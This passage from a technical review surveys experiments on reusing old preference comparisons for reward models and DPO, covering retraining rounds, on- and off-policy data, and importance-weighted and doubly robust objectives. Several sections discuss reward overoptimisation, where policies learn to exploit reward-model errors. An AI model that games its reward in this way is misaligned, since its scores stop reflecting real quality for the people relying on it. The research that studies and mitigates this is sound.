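A good way to test a reward model's training set is to optimise a policy against the reward model and track the true quality of the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues did this over repeated rounds, keeping, sampling or discarding the old comparisons. More experiments have trained a policy without a reward model, but they provide less direct evidence about reuse because most of them use responses from an unrelated model instead of an earlier version of the same one.

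### Four rounds of reward model training

In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating human feedback. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better response. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters and reset the policy to its original supervised version. They optimised the policy against the new reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm), using a very weak KL penalty so that the policy could change enough for overoptimisation to show.

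By the fourth round, the three options were the newest batch of 1,000 comparisons, the full log of 4,000, and a sample of 1,000, about 250 from each round. Most results average eight training runs with different random seeds, but the newest-batch option had only four runs.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200. By the fourth round, none of the three options led to such a collapse. Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest gold score, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, and it already led in the second round. Sampling did slightly better than keeping only the newest batch. Ensuring that each instruction appeared exactly once in the sample made little difference.

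The sample and the newest batch both contain 1,000 comparisons, so comparing them shows the effect of age. Replacing three quarters of the new comparisons with old ones did no harm and may have helped slightly. The full log has the same mix of ages as the sample, so the difference between those two shows the effect of quantity. Most of the benefit of keeping everything therefore came from having four times as much data. The newest batch also had fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed, so the benefit may be much smaller for a developer whose newest batch holds 100,000.

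No reward model in the experiment was trained on 4,000 comparisons from the newest policy alone, so the results can't show how many new comparisons an old one is worth. Developers need to know this to decide how much new data to buy.

Resetting the policy each round probably also makes old data more useful. Training restarts from the model that wrote the responses in the first batch, and the policy then moves towards the kind of responses found in later batches. The reward model has to be accurate throughout this shift, and the newest batch covers only part of it. A developer who continues training from the latest model has less need for the earliest comparisons.

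A reward model with 70 million parameters probably can't reproduce every judgement of one with 7 billion, so the old comparisons may have added some lasting bias. If they did, the benefit of 3,000 extra comparisons outweighed it, but in a larger log the bias could outweigh the benefit.

Using only the newest batch did better on one measure. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of scores from the trained reward model and the gold model, after giving both the same mean and variance. The distributions stayed close throughout the fourth round with only the newest batch, but with the full log they moved apart again as the policy got far from its starting point. However, two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and still give their high scores to different responses, so the gold score is better evidence of quality.

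*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) hypothesizes that first-round comparisons help stop a reward model from forgetting what it learned, while comparisons between the updated policy's responses and its predecessor's give better guidance in later rounds. The sample's small lead over the newest batch fits this hypothesis, but four seeds are too few to confirm it.

### Old reward models and old policies

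A developer can also keep old reward models instead of old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues trained one reward model on each batch and combined the models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters to form a single model. Averaging scores requires running every old reward model during training, while averaging parameters requires running only the combined model.

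With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging them gave no significant gain over using the newest one alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging substantially improved both the mean and lowest scores, and by the fourth round the results were close to those from keeping all the data. Combining old reward models may therefore be a reasonable alternative when a developer has to delete old records, provided the models are large enough. The experiment tested only these two sizes, both very small by current standards.

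The policy's starting point also had a large effect. Resetting the policy to the supervised model in every round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A policy that was reset each round improved every time with the same sampling of old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policy's failure partly to a loss of variety in its responses, which limited further optimisation.

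In another experiment, each round started partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. This raised the average gold score from round to round but could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. Better comparisons may therefore be unable to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier reward model. The drawback of resetting the policy is that each round has to relearn what the previous round learned.

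Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every option. The gold model stayed fixed and all the instructions came from one dataset, so the experiment did not test preference drift or a change in prompts. The results support keeping old comparisons when only the responses have changed and data are scarce.

### Reward models and policies with different origins

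A developer who keeps the old comparisons must still choose which model to train on them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a reward model can train a policy poorly if the two started from different models. They used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before PPO, this policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests of knowledge and skill. A DPO model trained on the same preference data as some of the reward models scored 60.3.

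The policy performed about as well as the DPO model when the reward models shared its origin and training prompts, even though those reward models' benchmark accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%. It did much worse with reward models that started from a Llama Instruct model, including some with top benchmark scores. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The starting model mattered more than the prompts, and the gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

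The mismatch mattered much less when the reward model only chose among finished responses. Tülu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. Across these reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. The mismatch may matter less here because the 16 responses all come from the policy's usual output, whereas PPO keeps moving the policy towards responses that the reward model may score incorrectly.

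The starting model can matter for other reasons. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved reward models by 3% to 14%. But general quality does not easily explain the PPO result, because the Llama-based reward models did well on the benchmark and still trained the policy poorly.

For continual training, this is a reason to retrain the reward model from the current model's family instead of reusing an old one. Malik and colleagues similarly advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than the model itself. But they tested only one policy, and they varied the reward model's starting point, not the age of the comparisons, so their results do not show that a reward model needs comparisons generated by earlier models in its own family.

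### Direct training on stored pairs

Two experiments from 2024 shaped the view that direct training needs fresh responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared two uses of the same log. The offline method trained a policy directly on the stored pairs with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss. The online method first trained a preference model on those pairs. The policy then generated new pairs of responses throughout training, and the preference model labelled them for the same IPO loss.

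A gold model with 11 billion parameters supplied the original labels, while the policies and preference models had 770 million. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at a given KL divergence. Since online training had no additional gold labels, its advantage came from how it used the original ones.

Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, because the policy trained on each pair when it would have generated that pair itself. When the pairs were fully shuffled, the policy did little better than one trained on the original log, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations. Light shuffling did not hurt performance. A developer who pools logs from several model versions gets something similar to the fully shuffled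 data, where each pair is very different from what the policy would generate for much of training.

Better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained a policy offline from the supervised model, using pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. The offline policy improved only slightly. Pairs generated by a model close to the supervised starting point did help. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise, which is to generate one batch from the current model before training and mix it with existing data. This avoids having to judge new pairs throughout training.

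Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the harm from older samples depends on which responses are best. They varied how many responses a policy generated before training on them, so larger batches contained older samples. In one task, the best responses were the shortest, which the starting model was unlikely to produce, and older samples slowed learning. In another, the ideal length was the dataset's average of 203 tokens, and using older samples made little difference.

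Stale samples caused the same harm in an experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a simulated human judge on AlpacaFarm. Using each sample for several updates did less harm. With PPO, eight updates on each batch worked about as well as one, probably because PPO limits the effect of samples that have become unlikely. Old responses may therefore be good enough for a small adjustment in tone, but less useful for teaching behaviour that the current model rarely shows. The experiment measured staleness only within a single training run, where even the oldest samples are much closer to the policy than responses from an earlier release.

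### Responses from stronger and weaker models

Later experiments show that fresh responses are not always best for DPO. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice ...*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using either the model's own responses or stored ones from UltraFeedback, which come from many different models. One preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare each response with GPT-4's and corrects for the advantage of longer responses.

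| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored, one round | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own, one round | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which had already received extensive post-training, always gained more from its own responses than from stored ones. Zephyr, which had received only supervised training, did best when trained on stored responses first and then on its own. Phi-2 did better with stored data each time, but the differences are too small to mean much.

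Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that training has two stages. At first, the model rarely writes good responses, so it benefits from seeing a wide variety. Once it writes well, it benefits more from high-quality examples. To separate the effects of quality and variety from the effect of which model wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback pairs but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as its own responses did (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback did (12.7).

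After a first round on UltraFeedback, the order of the three data sources reversed. More UltraFeedback data added 3.0 points, Llama-3's responses added 8.6, and Zephyr's own added 12.5. Quality alone does not readily explain why Zephyr's responses helped more than Llama-3's, because Llama-3 had the higher win rate at that point (24.6% against 20.8%). The difference suggests that a response's closeness to the current policy also matters, though the two sets of pairs may have differed in variety too.

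Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing the data. A judge compares the current model's responses with the stored responses to the same prompts, and the developer trains on whichever wins more often. Before training, Llama-3's responses won 62% of these contests, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%, which matches the results in the table. The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when its responses won 58% of the contests but stored data still gave a larger gain. In continual training, the current model usually writes better responses than its predecessors, so the test would normally favour new ones.

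Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found a similar pattern with stored responses from much stronger models. Their lightly trained model did better with responses from Qwen2.5-72B than with its own. This is weak confirmation of the Zephyr result, because both models are supervised versions of Mistral 7B from the same project. For models that had already received extensive instruction training, their own responses were better, again measured by win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

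| Trained model | Other source | Before DPO | Other model's responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B | 22.6% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.9% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B | 47.9% | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Athene-70B | 47.9% | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Training on Qwen's responses gave Llama-3 about 95% of the gain it got from its own responses, and gave Gemma 87%. Athene's responses gave Gemma only 45%, although Athene is also a 70-billion-parameter model. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, Qwen's responses and the model's own were nearly tied at 50.7% and 50.4%. Another model's responses can therefore be nearly as useful as fresh ones, but a developer can't tell whether they will be from that model's size.

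In Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, stored data improved the same Llama-3 model only a third as much as its own responses did in the first round. Qwen's better responses may explain much of this difference, although the two groups also used different reward models to choose the pairs. Responses in a developer's own log are usually worse because they come from earlier, weaker models. The good results with Qwen's responses are therefore weak evidence of how well an old log would work.

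Wang and colleagues improved on both sources by letting the stronger model write only the first few tokens of a response and having the trained model finish it. This raised Gemma's win rate to 71.9% and Llama-3's to 50.6%. A prefix of 2 to 10 tokens worked best, since longer ones made the response less typical of the trained model. In principle, a developer could reuse the openings of good responses from earlier models this way, but someone would have to judge the completed responses.

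### A weaker model's responses

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tested responses from a weaker model, which is closer to the situation of a developer with an old log. They trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO in seven languages, using either its own responses or those of aya-3B. A reward model scored 64 responses to each prompt, and each pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and one about two standard deviations below the average. The table shows the change in EuroLLM's score, in points, after training on all the languages together.

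| Responses | Danish | German | English | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| aya-3B's | +1.7 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

Training EuroLLM on its own responses worked better than training it on aya-3B's in five languages and worse in Danish and Italian, but the average difference was only 0.2 points. The gap was clearer in some cases when Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained on one language at a time. The Italian score then rose by 3.6 points with EuroLLM's own responses and fell by 0.5 with aya-3B's. On open-ended tasks, EuroLLM trained on its own responses had a win rate of 54% to 58% against its original version in all seven languages, according to the main judge, but the researchers did not run the same test with aya-3B's responses.

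Imitation was much more sensitive than DPO to which model wrote the responses. Training EuroLLM to imitate only the highest-scoring responses in all the languages changed its score by between −2.7 and +5.0 points when the responses were its own, and lowered it by 3.4 to 10.3 points when they came from aya-3B. DPO trains on the contrast between two responses, which can still be informative when both come from a weaker model.

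Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that a model's own data works better because of where the responses come from, not their quality. The experiment can't separate the two, because aya-3B is also the weaker model, scoring 3 to 17 points lower on the same tests. They also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7, so if they reused those samples here, aya-3B's pairs would have been less varied.

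Their test of even fresher data had the opposite result from Tang and colleagues' experiment. Generating new pairs throughout DPO training did not reliably improve scores on Danish tasks, while generating one batch beforehand raised them by about 0.6 points. They suggest that continual scoring lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors. The test covered only one language and used fewer responses per prompt, so it is weak evidence that fresh responses stop helping when the reward model is unreliable.

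None of these DPO experiments used human judgements of several generations of the same model. They show what happens when the responses come from a source other than the model being trained, but the effect of a comparison's age in a real log may be larger or smaller.

### Why the two uses differ

A reward model only has to rank responses, and it can apply what it learns from an old comparison to new responses. DPO trains the policy directly on the stored responses, and it can reduce its loss without making the chosen response more likely.

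Suppose the current model gives an old chosen response and an old rejected response a probability of 1% each. DPO could lower the chosen one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss has fallen because the chosen response is now five times as likely as the rejected one, but both have become less likely. The 1.4 percentage points they lost have gone to responses outside the comparison.

Tang and colleagues found that during offline training, policies became better at telling which stored response had won, with accuracy rising to between 60% and 70%, while the winning responses became less probable. Online policies stayed at about 50% or below on the same test but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had almost no relation to win rate, so learning to rank old responses did not make a policy good at writing new ones.

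A reward model trained on old data also has difficulty ranking new responses. In the same experiments, the preference model's accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original log, although it remained well above that of the policies used as classifiers. In Meta's production system, Nie and colleagues' reward models were right only about 55% to 60% of the time on later batches of one type of chat data. The case for keeping old comparisons is stronger for reward models, but it still depends on adding new ones. Llama 3's developers similarly trained the reward model on all available comparisons but used mainly recent batches for DPO.

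Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out a further problem with pairs from another source. If both responses are better than what the policy now writes, DPO still pushes the rejected one down relative to the chosen one. If both are worse, DPO still favours one of them. The second case is common in old logs because the current model has often improved on both responses.

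Their method, QRPO, avoids this by giving each response its own target. A reward model scores the stored response and several new responses from the reference policy. The quantile $q$ is the share of the new responses that score no higher than the stored one. The method then trains the policy towards

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{q}{\beta} - \log\big[\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big].$$

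With $\beta = 0.1$, the target makes a response more likely only if it scores at least as high as about 77% of the reference policy's own responses. An old chosen response that scores as high as 60% of them should become about a fifth as likely as before, even though a judge once preferred it, while one that scores as high as 95% should become about six times as likely. When the reference policy is the current model, the target compares old responses with what the model can already do.

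On programming problems, QRPO raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. Matrenok and colleagues did not test QRPO on comparisons from earlier versions of a model. QRPO also requires a reward model that can score old and new responses on the same scale, so errors in that reward model would affect the policy here too.

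## Experiments on reweighting old comparisons

Keeping, sampling and discarding all give equal weight to every comparison that stays in the training set. Experiments that used importance weights instead generally report better policies. However, some also changed other parts of training, and the weights were often so close to equal that they can explain little of the improvement.

### Refitting the reward model

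Ackermann and colleagues call their method off-policy corrected reward modelling. After the first batch of comparisons, it requires no new responses or judgements:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the starting model and collect judgements on them.
2. Train a reward model on these comparisons, all with a weight of 1.
3. Train the policy against the reward model with PPO, using a KL penalty towards the policy as it stood at the start of this stage.
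4. Reweight the original comparisons by how much more or less likely the current policy is to write each pair than the starting model was.
5. Refit the reward model on the weighted comparisons.
6. Make the current policy the new KL reference, reset PPO's optimiser and value network (which predicts how well responses will score), and return to step 3.

The KL reference moves because the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. After a successful refit, the reward model should be accurate near the current policy.

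Each stage lasted 100,000 training samples, and refitting the reward model more often gave worse results. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the value network is inaccurate just after a reset, so frequent resets disrupt training.

The starting model generated about 278,000 pairs of responses, and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled the better response in each pair. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response from the dataset.

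| Model and task | DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

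The first row averages three random seeds, and each of the others comes from a single run. The 6.9-billion-parameter model used GRPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of PPO. Using three stages beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 points on chat. The result for summaries also held when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for three stages.

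### The source of the gain

Ackermann and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, using Pythia 1B on summaries with one seed:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the value network and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without refitting the reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the three-stage method. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for moving the reference, because the reward model is no more accurate near the new reference than it was before.

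A simpler explanation is that the policy was allowed to move further. With a fixed reward model and exact optimisation, each stage multiplies the policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them. After three stages, the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(3\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which a single stage would reach with a third of the penalty. Lowering the penalty in ordinary PPO did improve its gold score, but not to the level of the full method. The main comparison still used a penalty of 0.05 for most of the Pythia runs, although 0.03 later proved better for PPO with Pythia 1B. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from an overly strong penalty in the baseline, though Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty for their own method either.

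The remaining 4.2 points might come from the importance weights, but the exponent of 0.001 made these almost uniform, turning a raw weight of $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) into 1.01. Ackermann and colleagues also used relative weights with $a = 0.9$, so no comparison could have a weight above 1.0023. A pair that had become $e^{50}$ times less likely still had a weight of 0.95.

They suggest choosing an exponent that roughly averages the log probability ratio over the tokens of a response. For their 106-token chat responses, that exponent would be 1/106, or about 0.009, nine times the one they used.

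If the weights caused the gain, strengthening them with a larger exponent should change the win rate consistently. With two stages and no relative weighting, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, the pair that had become $e^{50}$ times less likely would have a weight of only 0.22, yet the policy did no better than at 0.001, where the weights are nearly equal.

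Refitting may also help because two reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first may lose that advantage under the second. The gap could also be noise, since the win rate had a standard deviation across three seeds of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 points for the three-stage method. A run that refits the reward model with equal weights would help separate these explanations, but Ackermann and colleagues do not report one. It would need little compute, because each refit took less than an hour on eight GPUs, compared with almost three hours for each stage of PPO.

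Their small demonstration gives better evidence for the weights themselves. Each response was a point in a plane, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model had only four hidden units, too few to represent that reward. With full importance weights, the refitted reward model became accurate again near the current policy, and three rounds brought the policy close to the best possible reward, while ordinary PPO stalled early. The result agrees with the theory for a misspecified reward model, but two-coordinate responses avoid the extreme weights that long texts produce.

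### Weighted preference optimisation

Weights can also be added to direct training. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, imagine that the current policy writes new pairs and the developer keeps only those that already have a label in the log. Each logged pair would then appear in proportion to the current probabilities of its two responses. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) imitates this by multiplying a pair's DPO loss by $w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)$, where

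$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long response does not get a tiny weight just because it is long.

The policy is less certain on some prompts than on others, which would give even its own responses uneven weights. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that position. Suppose the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$, so the tokens contribute factors of 1.32, 0.79 and 0.53.

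Zhou and colleagues trained on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Averaged over five seeds, a Mistral 7B model reached 24.4% with WPO, compared with 20.6% with DPO, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 33.8%, compared with 28.2%. Without the correction for uncertainty, the Mistral model reached 22.0%. They acknowledge that weighting does not fully close the gap to training on fresh responses.

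Most of WPO's improvement came from weighting by the rejected response. Weighting pairs only by the probability of that response worked about as well as WPO, while weighting only by the probability of the chosen one was usually worse than DPO. An old comparison may therefore be most useful for direct training when the current model still makes the mistake that the judge rejected, because otherwise there is little to correct.

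Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO leaves out the old model's probability. Suppose the old and current models both write response A 20% of the time and response B 1% of the time. Since the probabilities haven't changed, every record should have the same weight. Weighting by the current probability alone gives each copy of A 20 times the weight of each copy of B. But A already appears 20 times as often in the log, so its total weight becomes 400 times that of B.

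Length normalisation and the correction for uncertainty greatly reduce this distortion, but they do not supply the missing probability. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, which used the length-normalised version, WPO beat DPO in three of six settings and lost in the other three. WPO is still a reasonable heuristic when nobody knows which model wrote the responses, as often happens with public datasets.

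### Importance-sampled DPO

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, include the old model's probability. They multiply the DPO loss by

$$\min\left\{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r\mid x)},\ \epsilon\right\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a cap. In their experiments, the reference policy serves as the old model, although other models wrote the responses in some of the datasets. The weight changes as the policy trains.

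DPO has no separate KL penalty. Part of its loss has a similar effect, but only while the stored responses resemble what the policy writes. Nguyen and colleagues show this in an example with four possible responses. As the policy moves further, the direction in which this part of the loss pushes it becomes less similar to that of a true KL penalty, and can even partly oppose it. With importance weights, the two directions stayed similar.

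The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, with a gold reward model as the judge of summaries. Under a weak penalty, most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data and then got worse, while the weighted method kept improving or levelled off. A cap of about 2.7 worked best, with a win rate of about 92%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, the weighted method had a win rate of 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

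The weights worked largely by ending training early. As training made the stored responses less likely, their average weight fell, the updates shrank, and the policy stopped at a moderate distance from its starting point. If the reference policy wrote the stored responses, the average weight should stay near 1 with full coverage and no cap on the weights, so a fall suggests that the policy is moving to responses missing from the log. Stopping there is sensible, but the policy learns nothing about the missing responses.

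If the log came from a much older model, the weights could already be tiny at the start of training. With 200-token responses and a typical difference of 20% per token, the median weight is 0.0003, so most of the log would have almost no effect on training from the first update onward. This problem did not arise for Nguyen and colleagues because they began with a policy identical to the reference policy, so every weight started at 1.

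### Doubly robust preference optimisation

A preference model can fill some of the gaps that weights leave. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) had already built a doubly robust training objective for language models, and Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, developed one for comparisons. They estimate how often the policy's responses would beat the old model's. For a logged pair $y_1, y_2$, let $Z$ be 1 if the judge preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat g(a,b)$ be the predicted probability that $a$ beats $b$. The estimate from one record is

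$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\rho(y_1)-\rho(y_2)\big]\big(Z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big), \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The first part uses only the preference model to compare new responses with the logged ones. The second part uses the model's error on the logged pair to correct that prediction. Suppose the model predicts that new responses beat $y_1$ half the time and $y_2$ 70% of the time, which averages to 60%. It gave $y_1$ a 60% chance of beating $y_2$, and the judge did prefer $y_1$, so its error was 0.4. If $\rho$ is 2 for $y_1$ and 0.5 for $y_2$, the correction is 0.5 × (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.3. This raises the estimate for this record to 90%, which the method averages with the estimates from the other records.

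Like other doubly robust estimates, this one needs only one of its two ingredients to be correct, either the preference model or the old model's probabilities. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. The weights are also less extreme than in the previous methods because each ratio involves only one response. For 200-token responses with a typical difference of 10% per token, the normal approximation gives an effective share of 14% for single-response weights and 1.8% for pair weights.

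Xu and colleagues tested the estimate on film reviews for which they knew the true answer. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the old model with one that had not been fine-tuned, or both. The estimate hardly improved after 800 records when they replaced both, but the error was much smaller when they replaced only one.

They then trained policies on this estimate, with a KL penalty and clipped weights. On summaries, the method beat seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On dialogue, a version with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly matched DPO. These comparisons test complete methods, so they do not measure how much the weighted correction added to the preference model.

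The method suits old logs in that Xu and colleagues suggest a workaround when several models wrote the responses or the responses' probabilities are missing, which is to fit a substitute old model to all the logged responses. But their formula assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent. If a log pools several model versions and both responses in each pair came from the same version, they are not independent, so the substitute would not fully correct the estimate.

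### Adapting to unlabelled responses

Developers can generate as many new responses from the current model as they want, but collecting judgements of them is expensive. Some methods therefore use unlabelled responses from the current model to adapt a reward model trained on old comparisons.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model called DIAL on labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another. Alongside the reward output, a critic tries to tell the two sources apart from the model's internal features. The model learns to score the labelled comparisons correctly while making the sources look alike to the critic. If $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change, they prove that

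$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on old data} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one set of data must move to match the other. Unlike an importance weight, this distance stays meaningful when the two sets do not overlap.

DIAL worked well when the sources differed in ways that should not affect the judgement. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained on English legal questions and scoring Korean translations, DIAL raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, close to the 69% achieved with Korean labels. Moving from short arguments to full student essays was harder. DIAL raised the correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.58, but training on labelled essays gave 0.86.

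Wu and Choudhury did not test a change from an old model to a new one, where matching the two sources could do harm. If the current model makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor, their responses differ in accuracy, and training the reward model to hide that difference could make it worse at detecting errors.

As a policy trains, a reward model tends to give its responses to a prompt very similar scores. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, by Dou, Liu and colleagues, addresses this problem with a method called MetaRM. MetaRM first takes a trial step that spreads out the scores of several new responses. It then computes the loss on old comparisons at the trial parameters and uses the gradient to update the original parameters. This gives more influence to old comparisons that also help to separate the new responses, so it is a form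 of reweighting that doesn't use probability ratios.

With Llama 2 7B, the policy's win rate against its supervised version rose over the first three rounds on dialogue and the first four on summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate on helpfulness rose from 39% to 73%, then fell to 67% in the fourth round. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the six-point drop could be chance. No baseline retrained an ordinary reward model for the same number of rounds, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra training.

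Spreading scores further apart does not necessarily make them more accurate. The trial step uses no preference labels for the new responses, so all information about which response is better comes from the old comparisons. Dou and colleagues found that MetaRM kept its accuracy on held-out old comparisons, but did not report its accuracy on labelled pairs from the new policy.

Generating labels automatically has had mixed results. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that groups the current policy's responses by meaning and treats responses from the largest group as better than the others. A reward model retrained with these labels led to a worse policy than ordinary PPO in three of four settings, although they had to reimplement the method themselves. The most common response is not always the best one, and a policy that has learned a bad behavior will repeat it often.

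### Importance weights in large networks

A more general objection is that weights stop mattering when a network is large enough to fit all its training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with relative class weights from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training but had almost no effect after 1,000 passes through the data. By then, networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed (78%). The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

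The Bradley-Terry loss shows why. Once the reward model scores a chosen response well above the rejected one, with a gap of $z$, the comparison's pull on the parameters is about $e^{-z}$. With a weight of $w$, it becomes

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as reducing the gap by 2.3. This matters a lot when typical gaps are 1 or 2, but hardly at all once the network has memorised the data and the gaps have grown to 50.

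Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this fading. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes it to the loss function and proposes losses that shrink more slowly. If the loss falls as $1/z$, a comparison with weight 10 has a gap about 3.2 times as large as one with weight 1 when both exert the same pull, and this ratio does not fade with training. Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalisation and L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weighting's effect, but its strength then depends on an unrelated setting.

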